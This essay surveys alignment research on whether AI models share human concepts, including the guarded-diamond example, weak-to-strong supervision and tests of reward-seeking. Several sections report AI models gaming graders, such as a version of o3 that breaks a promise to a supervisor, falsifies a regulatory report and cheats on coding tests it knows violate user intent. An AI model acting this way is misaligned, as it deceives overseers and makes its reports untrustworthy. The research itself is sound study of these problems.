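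With a third sign of the same quality, only about one useless compound would pass. Concepts that show up in many places offer this advantage, but it depends on the errors being independent. An AI that designs compounds to improve all the signs might find a drug that makes people cheerful, sleepy and relaxed without relieving their pain. All the signs would then improve because of the drug's other effects, and adding more signs of the same sort wouldn't reveal that the pain remained.

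The theorem remains true after this happens, but the probabilities it concerned no longer describe Ana. Sometimes a new set of natural concepts replaces the old one. If a drug leaves the sensation of pain but removes the distress, a careful observer might find two natural latents instead of one. People and the AI could agree completely about both and still have to decide which one Ana had wanted to get rid of.

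### The things people value and how they value them

Wentworth made clear in his comments on *Alignment By Default* that he is more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that human values themselves are. He later put at least 85% probability on the natural abstraction hypothesis being true and those things being natural abstractions, but he stayed agnostic about values.

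He explained on AXRP why the distinction matters. The world was made of quantum fields long before anyone had heard of them, so a person's values can't be a function of the fields. They must be a function of things in that person's picture of the world. If those things are Λ₁, Λ₂ and so on, the person's values are V(Λ₁, Λ₂, ...). The natural abstraction hypothesis is a reason to expect people and an AI to share the Λs, but a much weaker reason to expect them to share V. An AI could know exactly what forests and hospitals are, but studying them wouldn't show it how many trees people would cut down to build a hospital.

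Sharing the Λs already helps a lot with superhuman tasks, because when someone asks for a cure or a sealed store, the AI has the right thing in mind even if its methods are strange. For a new society, though, most of the difficulty is in V.

One reader noted that calling human values natural could mean that many minds would form the concept anywhere, or only that minds living among humans would form it. Many alien civilisations would have the concept of a sphere without ever meeting a human. Few would have a concept of the exact shape of the human body, but any that lived among us would soon form one. Human values are probably like the shape of the body. An AI surrounded by people would have a concept of what they value, but the concept itself would not lead it to value the same things.

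Another reader thought "justice" was a less promising candidate for a natural abstraction than "tree" because it depends on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history. The reader also said that powerful people can make an odd concept natural by acting on it. For example, once judges decide cases by their idea of justice, anyone who wants to predict the courts has to learn that idea. Wentworth suspects that kindness and cooperation are more likely to be natural abstractions than human values as a whole, but perhaps only in a world full of human minds.

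### Concepts that depend on the mind that uses them

In June 2024 Wentworth wrote *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* to find the smallest change that would turn his views into Yudkowsky's. His best guess was that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. If people's concepts couldn't be translated faithfully into an AI's, the AI couldn't follow instructions as people meant them. It might keep "humans" around but mean something else by the word. Wentworth agreed that a 99% chance of disaster would be reasonable in that case, and he gave roughly a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky was right to reject the hypothesis.

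Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was more moderate. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects less overlap between human and AI concepts when they involve possible actions, and much less still when they involve facts about the thinker. His example is "easy to understand", which people judge by noticing how much effort something takes them. An AI might have nothing like effort, and might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method would work on them.

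He called human values and corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to accept correction, "heavily reflective concepts". The boundary of a reflective concept depends partly on the mind that holds it, though most people assume the boundary is out in the world. One reader gave "appealing" as another example and contrasted it with "apple", "gluon" and "marriage". "Marriage" was perhaps a poor contrast, since a priest and a registrar can disagree about whether a couple was ever married. Another reader explained that values would be reflective because people care a great deal about whether they are happy or in pain, and about controlling their own futures. A robot whose only goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the universe, by contrast, hardly has to refer to itself.

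The main answer to Yudkowsky is that human minds are part of the world, so anything people strongly influence is hard to predict without predicting people. One commenter argued that representing people's goals is an efficient way to do that. The commenter expected an AI to represent even what people would value after more reflection, and compared it to a teacher, who can better predict students' mistakes on a maths problem by knowing the right answer. Similarly, an AI could better predict people who are struggling to explain their ideals if it knew what they meant.

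This seems right as far as it goes, and it answers the claim that an AI would have no such concept. Whether Leila finds a page easy to understand is a fact about Leila, and an AI can learn it without finding anything easy or hard itself. But the pressure to predict people pushes an AI to model the boundaries they actually draw, so the teacher's method works less well when the problem has no right answer. If people have never drawn a boundary, as with the treatment that removes the desire for privacy, an accurate predictor will learn that they say yes to some descriptions of the treatment and no to others.

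Predicting what people would say also reproduces their mistakes. In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth imagined an AI that models the entire world as quantum fields, so that its model includes people but uses no human concepts to describe them. He doesn't expect real AIs to work like this. A reader asked why it would matter if they did, since such an AI could always predict whether a person would say something counted as, for example, "the company" or "accepting" a plan. This is a good reply for familiar cases, but on superhuman tasks what people would say may be wrong. An AI that relies on predicting it is a human simulator, and would report that the waste store was safe whenever the engineers would have believed so.

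A third commenter compared people to a thermostat. One could say that a thermostat wants its sensor, the room or the whole world to be at 20°C. Even a clever interpreter couldn't tell which, because the thermostat is too simple for there to be an answer. People are much more complex and can object to a bad interpretation, but the comparison seems to fit matters on which they have never formed a preference.

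Wentworth returned to the exchange about a year and a half later and accepted that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" as people do. He thought the human version might still be a natural concept for predicting people, and that developers could use it if they didn't expect the AI to care about it. Carlsmith likewise distinguishes knowing what helpfulness means from being motivated by it. Wentworth also said that what he most wants from a powerful AI at first is difficult science and engineering, which shouldn't need many reflective concepts. That fits Ana's drug and the waste store quite well, as long as the AI's report to the engineers counts as engineering. But telling the engineers what they have overlooked requires some idea of what they would find misleading.

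He had also come to doubt that corrigibility is reflective. An AI that treats its task as one step in somebody else's plan has reasons not to interfere with the other steps, and these reasons don't seem to depend much on what kind of mind it has. If so, accepting correction could be a more natural target than human values. A commenter on *The Plan* was more pessimistic about values, because how people's values develop as they learn and reflect probably depends on how their minds are built. An AI with a different kind of mind might start with the same values and develop them differently.

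### Do different networks form the same concepts?

Experiments on neural networks can test part of this. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The researchers compared 78 vision models by checking which pictures each model treated as most similar to a given picture. The models that performed best on a range of tasks also agreed most with one another.

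Huh and colleagues then compared models that had seen only pictures with models that had read only text, using about 1,000 captioned pictures. For each item, they counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours the two models shared. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the highest score was about 0.16 out of 1, compared with about 0.01 by chance. The models clearly have something in common, though Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. A test with 1,000 assorted pictures also mostly measures coarse similarity, such as whether both models group boats together.

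A 2025 test found a closer match between models of the same type. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues translated one text model's internal representations into another's without training on matched examples. The best translations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the true representations, where 1 means exactly the same direction.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) are more critical in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They show that larger networks can get higher similarity scores just because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall layout of the representations disappeared. Image and text models still matched to a significant extent in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. This is some support for shared clusters but weaker support for shared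 boundaries, since two models can both place whales close to fish and to other mammals and still classify whales differently.

It is also unclear how much of the agreement comes from the world itself. People took the photographs, chose what to write about and built the networks, so the models may have converged on the world as humans record it. This matters a lot for the stronger claim that any capable learner would arrive at human concepts, but less for ordinary use, where developers want those concepts.

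People and image networks that both recognise ordinary pictures can disagree about unusual ones. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019) tested both on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96% of the time, compared with 22% for a standard network. Both could recognise ordinary cats because shape and fur go together in ordinary photographs. Training the network on pictures with unreliable textures raised its figure to 81%, but somebody had to know which unusual pictures to train it on.

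### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero avoids the problem of human data because it trained by self-play. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts inside the program that people didn't already have and tested whether strong players could learn them.

Researchers searched AlphaZero's internal activity for directions that distinguished the line of play it chose from worse alternatives. They kept a direction only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn the concept from example positions, and only if it seemed more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in other examples, and tried a new set of positions.

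| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Every player improved, but each set contained only 12 or 16 positions, so the fourth player's gain was just one extra solution. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The selection also favoured concepts that were easy to teach. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts, but it gives little indication of how many they can't learn.

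This is the most encouraging evidence for superhuman tasks with clear goals. If grandmasters can learn a new idea from a program that never saw a human game, chemists might be able to learn why an AI's molecule works and could then judge it for themselves. But the evidence has almost no bearing on values, because AlphaZero and the grandmasters had the same goal, winning, and the rules of chess define winning in every position, however strange.

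The comparisons of pictures and text don't test values in new cases either, because they concern how models represent things that people have photographed and described many times. A more relevant experiment would take a concept such as consent or manipulation, find cases where some of its usual signs are present and others are absent, and compare how people and models apply it. Even if they agreed, the models might have learned to apply it that way from human writing, which would be fine for most purposes. The cases are harder when people disagree with each other or change their answers depending on how the question is worded.

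## Experiments on how trained models extend human judgments to harder cases

A model that agrees with people about every familiar case may have learned to report what is true, or only to predict what people would say. The Alignment Research Center's 2021 example of the guarded diamond shows why the two are hard to distinguish with ordinary training.

### Two ways to answer a question about the vault

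In the example by Christiano and colleagues, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each of many possible sequences of actions, and the AI carries out a sequence whose forecast video people would rate highly. If a sequence produces a reassuring video by tampering with the camera, the predictor must have accounted for the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't have forecast the video correctly.

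To extract this information, developers add a second output to the predictor. This "reporter" uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can't label the hard cases reliably, so the developers train the reporter on easy ones, in which a weaker AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will still answer truthfully when the tampering is subtle.

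If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, for example, a direct translator would look for the diamond among those points and report whether it is inside the vault. A human simulator would instead report what a person who saw the video and the list of actions would conclude. Both would report that the diamond is gone when the theft is obvious, but the simulator would report that it is safe when the theft is too clever for people to detect.

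If people answer 10,000 training questions and get 50 wrong, the simulator matches all 10,000 answers but the translator matches only 9,950, so training favours the simulator. If people made no mistakes, both would match every answer. Careful labelling can therefore remove the simulator's advantage but can't give the translator one. Christiano and colleagues think training might still find the translator, since the predictor has already done most of the computation the translator needs, but they don't consider this obvious. They would also rather not rely on extra cameras, because the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own AI.

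Some experiments test whether a model represents what is true or what people want, and others test whether it acts on what it represents. Many test only how closely its answers match human labels. These tests can prove less, because a model that only predicts what a human would say (a human simulator) would pass them perfectly.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Anthropic warns that if models come to write millions of lines of code that people can't parse, it could become very hard to tell whether they are doing what people intend. Researchers can't yet study that situation directly, so they often imitate it with two models. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) introduced the method, in which a small model plays the part of the human and a large one plays the superhuman AI. The small model learns from correct answers and then labels new questions, and the large model learns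 from those imperfect labels. Another copy of the large model learns from correct answers to show what it could have achieved. The researchers then calculate

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is a model's accuracy and the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct answers.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) repeated the procedure with open models. It used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to supervise a model with 14 billion parameters.

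| Type of question | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 46% |
| Reading comprehension | 64.9% | 65.9% | 89.9% | 4% |
| Common sense | 67.2% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 21% |

The student did better than its supervisor on all three, so it wasn't only copying the supervisor's mistakes. It seems to have used the labels partly as a hint about which of its own abilities to apply, though the hint worked very unevenly. This is some evidence that training can draw out knowledge the supervisor lacks, because the correct answers don't depend on what the supervisor believed.

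OpenAI's researchers also tried rewarding the student for sticking to its confident answers. In the replication, this raised the share of the gap recovered on science questions to 61%, but on reading comprehension it left the student below its supervisor. Lang and colleagues did better by training the student to predict whether it could answer a question correctly, and using the supervisor's labels only where it probably couldn't. They recovered 65%, 15% and 35% of the three gaps. However, the student learned to make this prediction from other questions whose answers the researchers already had.

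In the original 2023 results, strong models often recovered about half of the gap on ordinary language tasks, but usually only about a tenth when trained as reward models to predict which chatbot answers people preferred. The preference tests also measure only resemblance to human labels, so a student that recovered the entire gap would match the raters as well as the ceiling model does, including where the raters were wrong. On science questions, a student that recovered the entire gap would know as much science as the ceiling model.

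GENIES, a benchmark that Joshua Clymer and colleagues published in the same year, came closer to testing which concept a reward model had learned. They built 69 pairs of training and test sets that separated following instructions from other features of a good answer. By default, the reward models didn't learn to score how well an answer followed instructions, and instead favoured personas that resembled internet text. Methods that used the models' internal representations did better than ordinary training, but still often confused following instructions with something else. This counts against Wentworth's hope that ratings will pick out the right concept from those that pretraining supplies, though the models were small by today's standards.

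### Judges in unfamiliar territory

In these studies, the supervisor usually labels the same kind of case it learned from. People supervising superhuman work won't have that advantage, so Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, had weak image classifiers label unfamiliar pictures. One row of the table covers ordinary photographs, which were similar to those the supervisor had learned from. In the other three rows, the pictures came from cameras, hospitals or periods new to it.

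| Pictures to label | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 54.9% | 66.8% | 74.5% |
| Wildlife, new cameras | 43.8% | 46.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images, new period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 59.7% |

The student recovered about 61% of the gap on ordinary photographs but almost nothing on the unfamiliar pictures. The researchers also tested it on ordinary photographs distorted in 19 ways, and it did worse than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 distortions. Since the pictures have known answers, these are failures to extend knowledge rather than disagreements about taste.

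Jeon and colleagues got better results by using several supervisors instead of one. The student began with the pictures all the supervisors agreed on, then learned how much weight to give each supervisor. It usually gave the most weight to the most accurate one, without being told which that was. With three supervisors, accuracy on the wildlife pictures rose from 46.8% to 52.8%, still far below the ceiling. The supervisors differed only in the random numbers that started their training, and Jeon and colleagues are unsure whether this captures how much real experts differ. The setup may also miss how much experts have in common. If most experts fall for the same misleading plan, starting with the cases they agree on will teach the student that mistake.

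The same study also tested preferences. Supervisors that had learned to judge helpfulness labelled answers for harmlessness, and students then learned to write answers that those labels favoured. GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose the supervisor's answers over the comparison answers 59.8% of the time. The figure was 61.4% for a student with one supervisor, 64.0% for a student with three and 67.0% for the ceiling model. The students' gains were modest, and users might not choose the same answers as GPT-4o.

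People may also judge familiar cases well and then rely on the resulting reward model for unfamiliar ones. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of transfer in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, using six sets of preference judgments, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They trained each reward model on one set and tested it on the other two in its category. Students trained in the ordinary way on a weak supervisor's labels fell about 1.0 point short of the ceiling set by strong supervision on familiar data, but 6.4 points short on unfamiliar data.

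Mistakes in the weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points. The students would have lost the other 5.2 even if they had learned from the original labels. So if these results carry over to superhuman tasks, better judgments about the cases people can assess won't be enough. This fits poorly with Millidge's view that judging outcomes generalises further than achieving them, although he was comparing reward models with the models they train, which this experiment didn't do.

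Le and colleagues suspect that training on one set of preferences damages useful concepts from pretraining. Their remedy adds a penalty when the student's internal representation of an answer moves away from that of the original pretrained network:

training loss = disagreement with the labels + λ × change in representation.

The penalty resembles the KL penalty in ordinary feedback training, but it keeps a model's concepts, rather than its outputs, close to those it learned from human text. When students trained on one helpfulness set were tested on another, the penalty raised their advantage over the supervisor from 0.6 to 4.4 points. On average, though, it reduced the shortfall on unfamiliar data only from 6.4 to 5.5 points. In one case, the student remained worse than its supervisor no matter how the researchers adjusted the penalty.

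Some of this shortfall may come from raters wanting different things rather than from the model's mistakes. The sets differ in their prompts, answer styles and instructions to raters. If one group of raters valued brevity and another valued detail, a model that had learned the first group's preferences perfectly would still agree less with the second group's labels. The experiment measures only agreement with labels, so it can't show how much of the loss comes from bad generalisation and how much from these differences in preference.

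### Labels from the model's own concepts

If human labels teach a model to copy human mistakes, one response is to do without them. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tried this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). Their program searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds mutually predictable, meaning that each label is easy to guess from all the others. Roughly, it looks for the set that maximises

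α × sum of log P(label | all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions,

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Two different answers to the same arithmetic problem, for example, would count as a contradiction if the program labelled both correct. The researchers then train the model on the labels that the search finds.

On tests of mathematics, common misconceptions and helpfulness, this worked about as well as training on correct labels and better than training on labels from crowdworkers. It also worked better than training on human labels for guessing a blogger's gender from a post, which models do much better than people. That makes it one of the few experiments of this kind in which the model was superhuman, though only at a narrow task with a known answer. Wen and colleagues then trained a reward model this way and used it to train an assistant based on Claude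 3.5 Haiku. Both did better than versions trained with human supervision.

These results are good evidence that pretrained models already represent concepts such as correctness and helpfulness, and that people don't always need to supply examples. But the method finds whichever concept is most prominent in the model, and people can't choose which one. When Wen and colleagues tested it on an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, its labels were no better than chance. A town's particular wishes for its bridge might be just as hard to find without asking the residents.

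Other researchers later ran stress tests on less convenient data. In some datasets, another feature was more prominent than truth. Others had many more examples of one answer than of the other, or included questions with no well-defined answer. None of the methods they tried handled any of these changes reliably, including methods that train on easy questions and hope the model will also answer harder ones correctly. Combining methods helped only partly.

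The first change matters most for the vault. Human beliefs are also coherent, so a complete set of them, errors included, might be as mutually predictable as the truth. A search for consistent labels could then arrive at a human simulator even though no human had labelled anything. Questions without a definite answer are more of a problem for the new society. A program that has to label each constitution good or bad will do so even if people's wants don't determine which label is right.

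### Plans that people prefer and plans that help them

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) measured how often people misjudge what they are shown, which the vault example doesn't establish, using plans that people could test immediately. They gave 126 people 300 arithmetic and trivia questions, each with two step-by-step plans written by language models. Before starting a question, people chose the plan they thought would help them more, or called it a tie. The researchers then gave them one of the two plans at random and recorded whether they answered correctly and how long they took.

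Some people are better at these questions than others, so the researchers couldn't just compare averages. They used a standard model from educational testing, in which

chance of a correct answer = σ(γ × (θ − β)).

Here θ is the person's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, γ measures how sharply the question separates skilled people from unskilled ones, and σ turns the result into a probability. A similar formula models speed. The more helpful of two plans for the same question is the one with the lower β.

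The plan that most people preferred was the more helpful one 52% of the time for arithmetic and 55.7% for trivia, compared with 50% for guessing. People did about as well with the plan they had rejected as with the one they had chosen, so they weren't choosing the plan that suited them personally. Six highly ranked reward models picked the more helpful plan between 51% and 60% of the time and were usually better at picking the plan that people preferred.

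In one question, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, making four free throws and five two-point shots in each, and people have to work out her average number of three-point shots per game. Most preferred a plan that started with the season's totals, perhaps because it looked familiar. Only 30% of those who used it got the right answer on their first try, while everyone who used the plan based on points per game did. In a trivia question, one appealing step was to look for a director's "biggest box office hit", but several people who followed it used the search engine and ended up on a page about a famous flop.

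There were only about seven attempts per plan, so the researchers must sometimes have misidentified the more helpful plan, which would make people look worse at choosing than they were. If the researchers were right three times in four, people's true success rate would be about 54% for arithmetic and 61% for trivia. That is still poor, considering that the questions were easy to understand and the fastest and most accurate people won an extra $50.

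This study tests the labels rather than any model's understanding of intent. Everyone wanted a correct answer quickly, but their choices were a bad guide to which plan would give them one. In the vault calculation, people got 50 labels in 10,000 wrong. Here, a translator that always identified the plan that would help would match people's choices only a little more than half the time, so training on those choices would strongly favor a simulator of first impressions. Balepur and colleagues recommend feedback from people who have used the plans, which could work for a new drug but not for the waste store.

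### Siding with the grader

A model might understand what people want and still aim for something else. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores the model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that does what they intend will behave identically to one that does whatever the grader rewards. This is the same difficulty as with the two reporters in the vault, except that it concerns the model's aims rather than its statements.

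In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish models that follow their developers from models that follow a grader. They gave two copies of a model thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards some behaviour and developers who want the opposite, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy should shift towards what its documents describe the developers as wanting if the model follows its developers, or towards what they describe the grader as rewarding if it follows the grader. Stating the grader's preference in a prompt would have been less reliable, because a capable model might not believe it or might recognise a test.

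The measure is the difference between two rates:

rate when the grader wants the behaviour and the developers don't − rate when the developers want it and the grader doesn't.

A positive number means the model sides with the grader. For most results, the researchers compared log-odds rather than plain rates so that they could still detect changes in behaviour that was already very common or very rare.

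The researchers first checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the developers and users, respectively. The method identified the target correctly in nearly every test, though the model trained to please users often still leaned slightly towards the grader. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but could finish its coding task only by breaking that promise.

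| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one example, the late version recalled from the documents that OpenAI's leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would run tests on the code, then made the promise and broke it. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. The late version also sided with the grader more than the early one on harmless matters such as the style of quotation marks, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks. Its choices between users, developers and an invented European law changed much less, so it hadn't just become more responsive to all instructions.

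This experiment tests the tendency to act on a model of intent more directly than the other experiments here. It also strengthens METR's finding that o3 recognised when its cheating went against the user's intention, because the researchers changed what the model believed and its behaviour changed accordingly. However, the documents described situations much like the promise test, and the increase was smaller and less consistent on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. Safety training, which these versions lacked, might have changed the result. But it might also have taught the model that graders reward honesty, in which case the model would look honest wherever it expected a grader to check.

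People or models that grade superhuman work will often be unable to tell whether it is good. A model that aims for their approval would then have a reason to make its work look good. In a conversation about the waste store, it would behave much like a human simulator, and it could do so even if it knew exactly what the engineers wanted and whether the store would leak.

### Stories about good AIs and rewards for good behaviour

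Developers might instead try to give a model better tendencies and hope that these carry over to cases nobody can judge. Marks and colleagues' idea that training selects a character suggests giving the model many examples of admirable AIs. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested this with a model similar to o4-mini. Between pretraining and reinforcement learning, researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well in difficult situations, another on the same number about AIs that choose badly, and a third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training, again without safety training.

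On multiple-choice questions resembling the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. The differences shrank on questions from a textbook and mostly disappeared in realistic conversations. When the copies had to act as agents, for example on coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, their average scores did not differ significantly. On one test of concern for people's long-term welfare, the copy trained on documents about bad AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good AIs. OpenAI has no good explanation for this, but suggests that training on descriptions of failures may make failures easier for the model to detect in later training.

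All three models did well on the written questions, so they could mostly recognise the better choice, but the extra documents had little lasting effect on how they acted. This is a reason for caution about expecting descriptions of good conduct to shape a model's behaviour. The experiment used one collection of fairly similar stories, though, and more varied or more numerous documents might work better.

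Changing the rewards worked much better. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and care about serious risks. In one conversation, a manager wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots before an important visit in 50 minutes. A good answer avoids rushing an update to the whole fleet and suggests trying it on a few idle robots. The researchers compared the new model with one that had the same amount of ordinary training, using 53 tests they hadn't trained it for. The new model scored higher on 44 tests and significantly lower on three, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.

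One version, whose special conversations were all about health, did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health. On programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Another version was trained on the full range of conversations but rewarded for ordinary helpfulness and obedience to instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests the researchers selected. So the gains seem to have come from what the training rewarded, not just from reading about difficult situations.

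Jagadeesh and colleagues also checked whether the model had simply learned to refuse more. It refused 23.9% of the test requests, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday ones, up from 1.5%. But it still did better than the ordinary model on 19 of 20 tests when they counted only requests that neither refused. It was also harder to corrupt. When they prompted the models to give bad medical advice, the ordinary model's average score on health tests fell from 0.40 to 0.14, and the new model's fell from 0.46 to 0.34.

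The two OpenAI studies don't strictly contradict each other, because one changed what a model read before reinforcement learning and the other changed the rewards during it, with different models and mostly different tests. Together, they suggest that a tendency to behave well can generalize broadly if training rewards it directly. That is encouraging for Carlsmith's proposal, which depends on good standards of conduct holding up in new situations.

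A model rewarded for good behaviour in many settings might learn to behave well, or it might learn that graders usually like good behaviour, and Højmark's results fit either explanation. Jagadeesh and colleagues partly addressed this problem with 16 tests based on real conversations with users. The new model did better on 14 of them, but by only 3.6 points on average. Those conversations don't look like artificial tests, but a model that treats every conversation as if a grader might read it would also do well on them. A better check would be to give the new model contradictory documents about what graders and developers want. Every test in the study had a scoring method that people could write down, so none shows how the model would behave where people can't recognise good work.

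### Cases without an answer key

Research on AI safety itself includes such cases, because a proposal may concern risks from systems that don't exist yet, so nobody can look up whether it would help. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to compare pairs of safety proposals, discuss their disagreements and then revise their scores. They kept as labels the judgments that the researchers reported strong confidence in. On the resulting 92 pairs, they estimated that human experts would agree with the labels 77% of the time. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time.

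With only 92 pairs, random guessing would typically score about 5 points above or below 50%, so 60% is not far outside the range expected from chance.

The model's lower score is also hard to interpret. The model may judge research badly, or it may judge it differently from the experts and sometimes be right. Baig and colleagues have no independent record of which proposals were better, so their test measures only agreement with expert labels. A model that scored 77% might be excellent at judging research or excellent at predicting researchers' judgments. Either ability would be useful for ordinary funding decisions, but someone who needs to know whether a plan for controlling a superhuman system will work would need a model that judges research well.

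A test with known answers avoids this problem, but it can only include cases that somebody can judge, because researchers need some way of knowing which answer is right. They can still hide the answer from the people or models that supply the training labels, as the weak-to-strong experiments do. In the vault, they could stage a theft that the labellers won't notice. The test would then distinguish a direct translator, which would report the theft, from a simulator of the labellers, which wouldn't. But a reporter that simulated the better-informed researchers would also pass. It would fail only on a theft that fooled the researchers too, and they couldn't mark that case.

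The small and large models in these experiments also differ from the humans and future models they stand in for. OpenAI's researchers pointed out in 2023 that human mistakes might be much easier for a future model to imitate than a small model's mistakes are for a large one, because pretraining data is full of human thinking. In that case, weak-to-strong results would be too optimistic. Pretraining data also includes text by people who knew the answers to many of the test questions, so the large model may be recalling what some humans know. On a superhuman task, there would be no such knowledge to recall.

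Researchers can still argue by analogy. If a training method works when they move from easy questions to hard ones, and again from hard questions to the hardest that anyone can mark, they have some reason to trust it a little beyond that point. The argument is stronger for the waste store, because whether it will leak is a matter of fact. Researchers could train a model on geological records up to a certain date and test how well it predicts later measurements. They would have to assume that forecasting 100,000 years ahead is hard for similar reasons to forecasting 50 years ahead, and Jeon's photographs show how quickly a method can fail when the cases change.

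These experiments may not apply to the new society, even by analogy. The formula for the gap recovered uses the score of a model trained on correct answers as its ceiling. If people have no definite preference about living contentedly without privacy, there are no correct answers to train on, so the gap recovered can't be calculated. Researchers could still test whether a model gives the same verdict when they reword the question, whether it says that people's preferences don't settle the matter, and whether it tells people which effects of the plan they would object to if they noticed them.

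## Machine-checked mathematics as a real case

Weak-to-strong experiments use a large model as a stand-in for a superhuman AI, but mathematics now offers real examples. In October 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved, in every dimension, the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet 字母榜, reported that this also settled two other famous problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. OpenAI announced at the same time that its model had proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, the basis of much of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. In November a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years.

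*Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the written Yang–Mills proof is 1,147 pages long. The computer version of the Riemann proof has about 17 million lines, according to *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), from the science outlet 果壳. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take about 16 years. Mathematicians can still rely on the proof because a computer has checked every line.

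### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. It treats a statement as a description of a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that kind. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a procedure that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. So a procedure that swaps the two halves of a pair proves "if A and B, then B and A". A long proof combines a vast number of such pieces, and a small program called the kernel applies a fixed set of rules to check that they fit together.

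People can therefore state a theorem and let an AI find the proof by any method. Without such a check, they have to rely on expert readers. In February 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems in *Our First Proof submissions* and warned that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Its October release contained 722 papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code turned out to contain a sign error and have been retracted.

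Lean can also catch human mistakes. The company Axiom used dozens of AI agents to write a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages. The Lean version took 24 days to write and is 43.1 million lines long, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they found a problem in one published argument during the work and had to use a different one.

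Limiting an AI to human-like outputs would be hopeless here. Even if a person would have written each line of the Riemann proof with 99% probability, the probability of them writing the whole proof would be about one in 10⁷⁴⁰⁰⁰. That doesn't matter, because a correct proof of a given statement is a well-defined goal, and the kernel can check whether the AI has achieved it.

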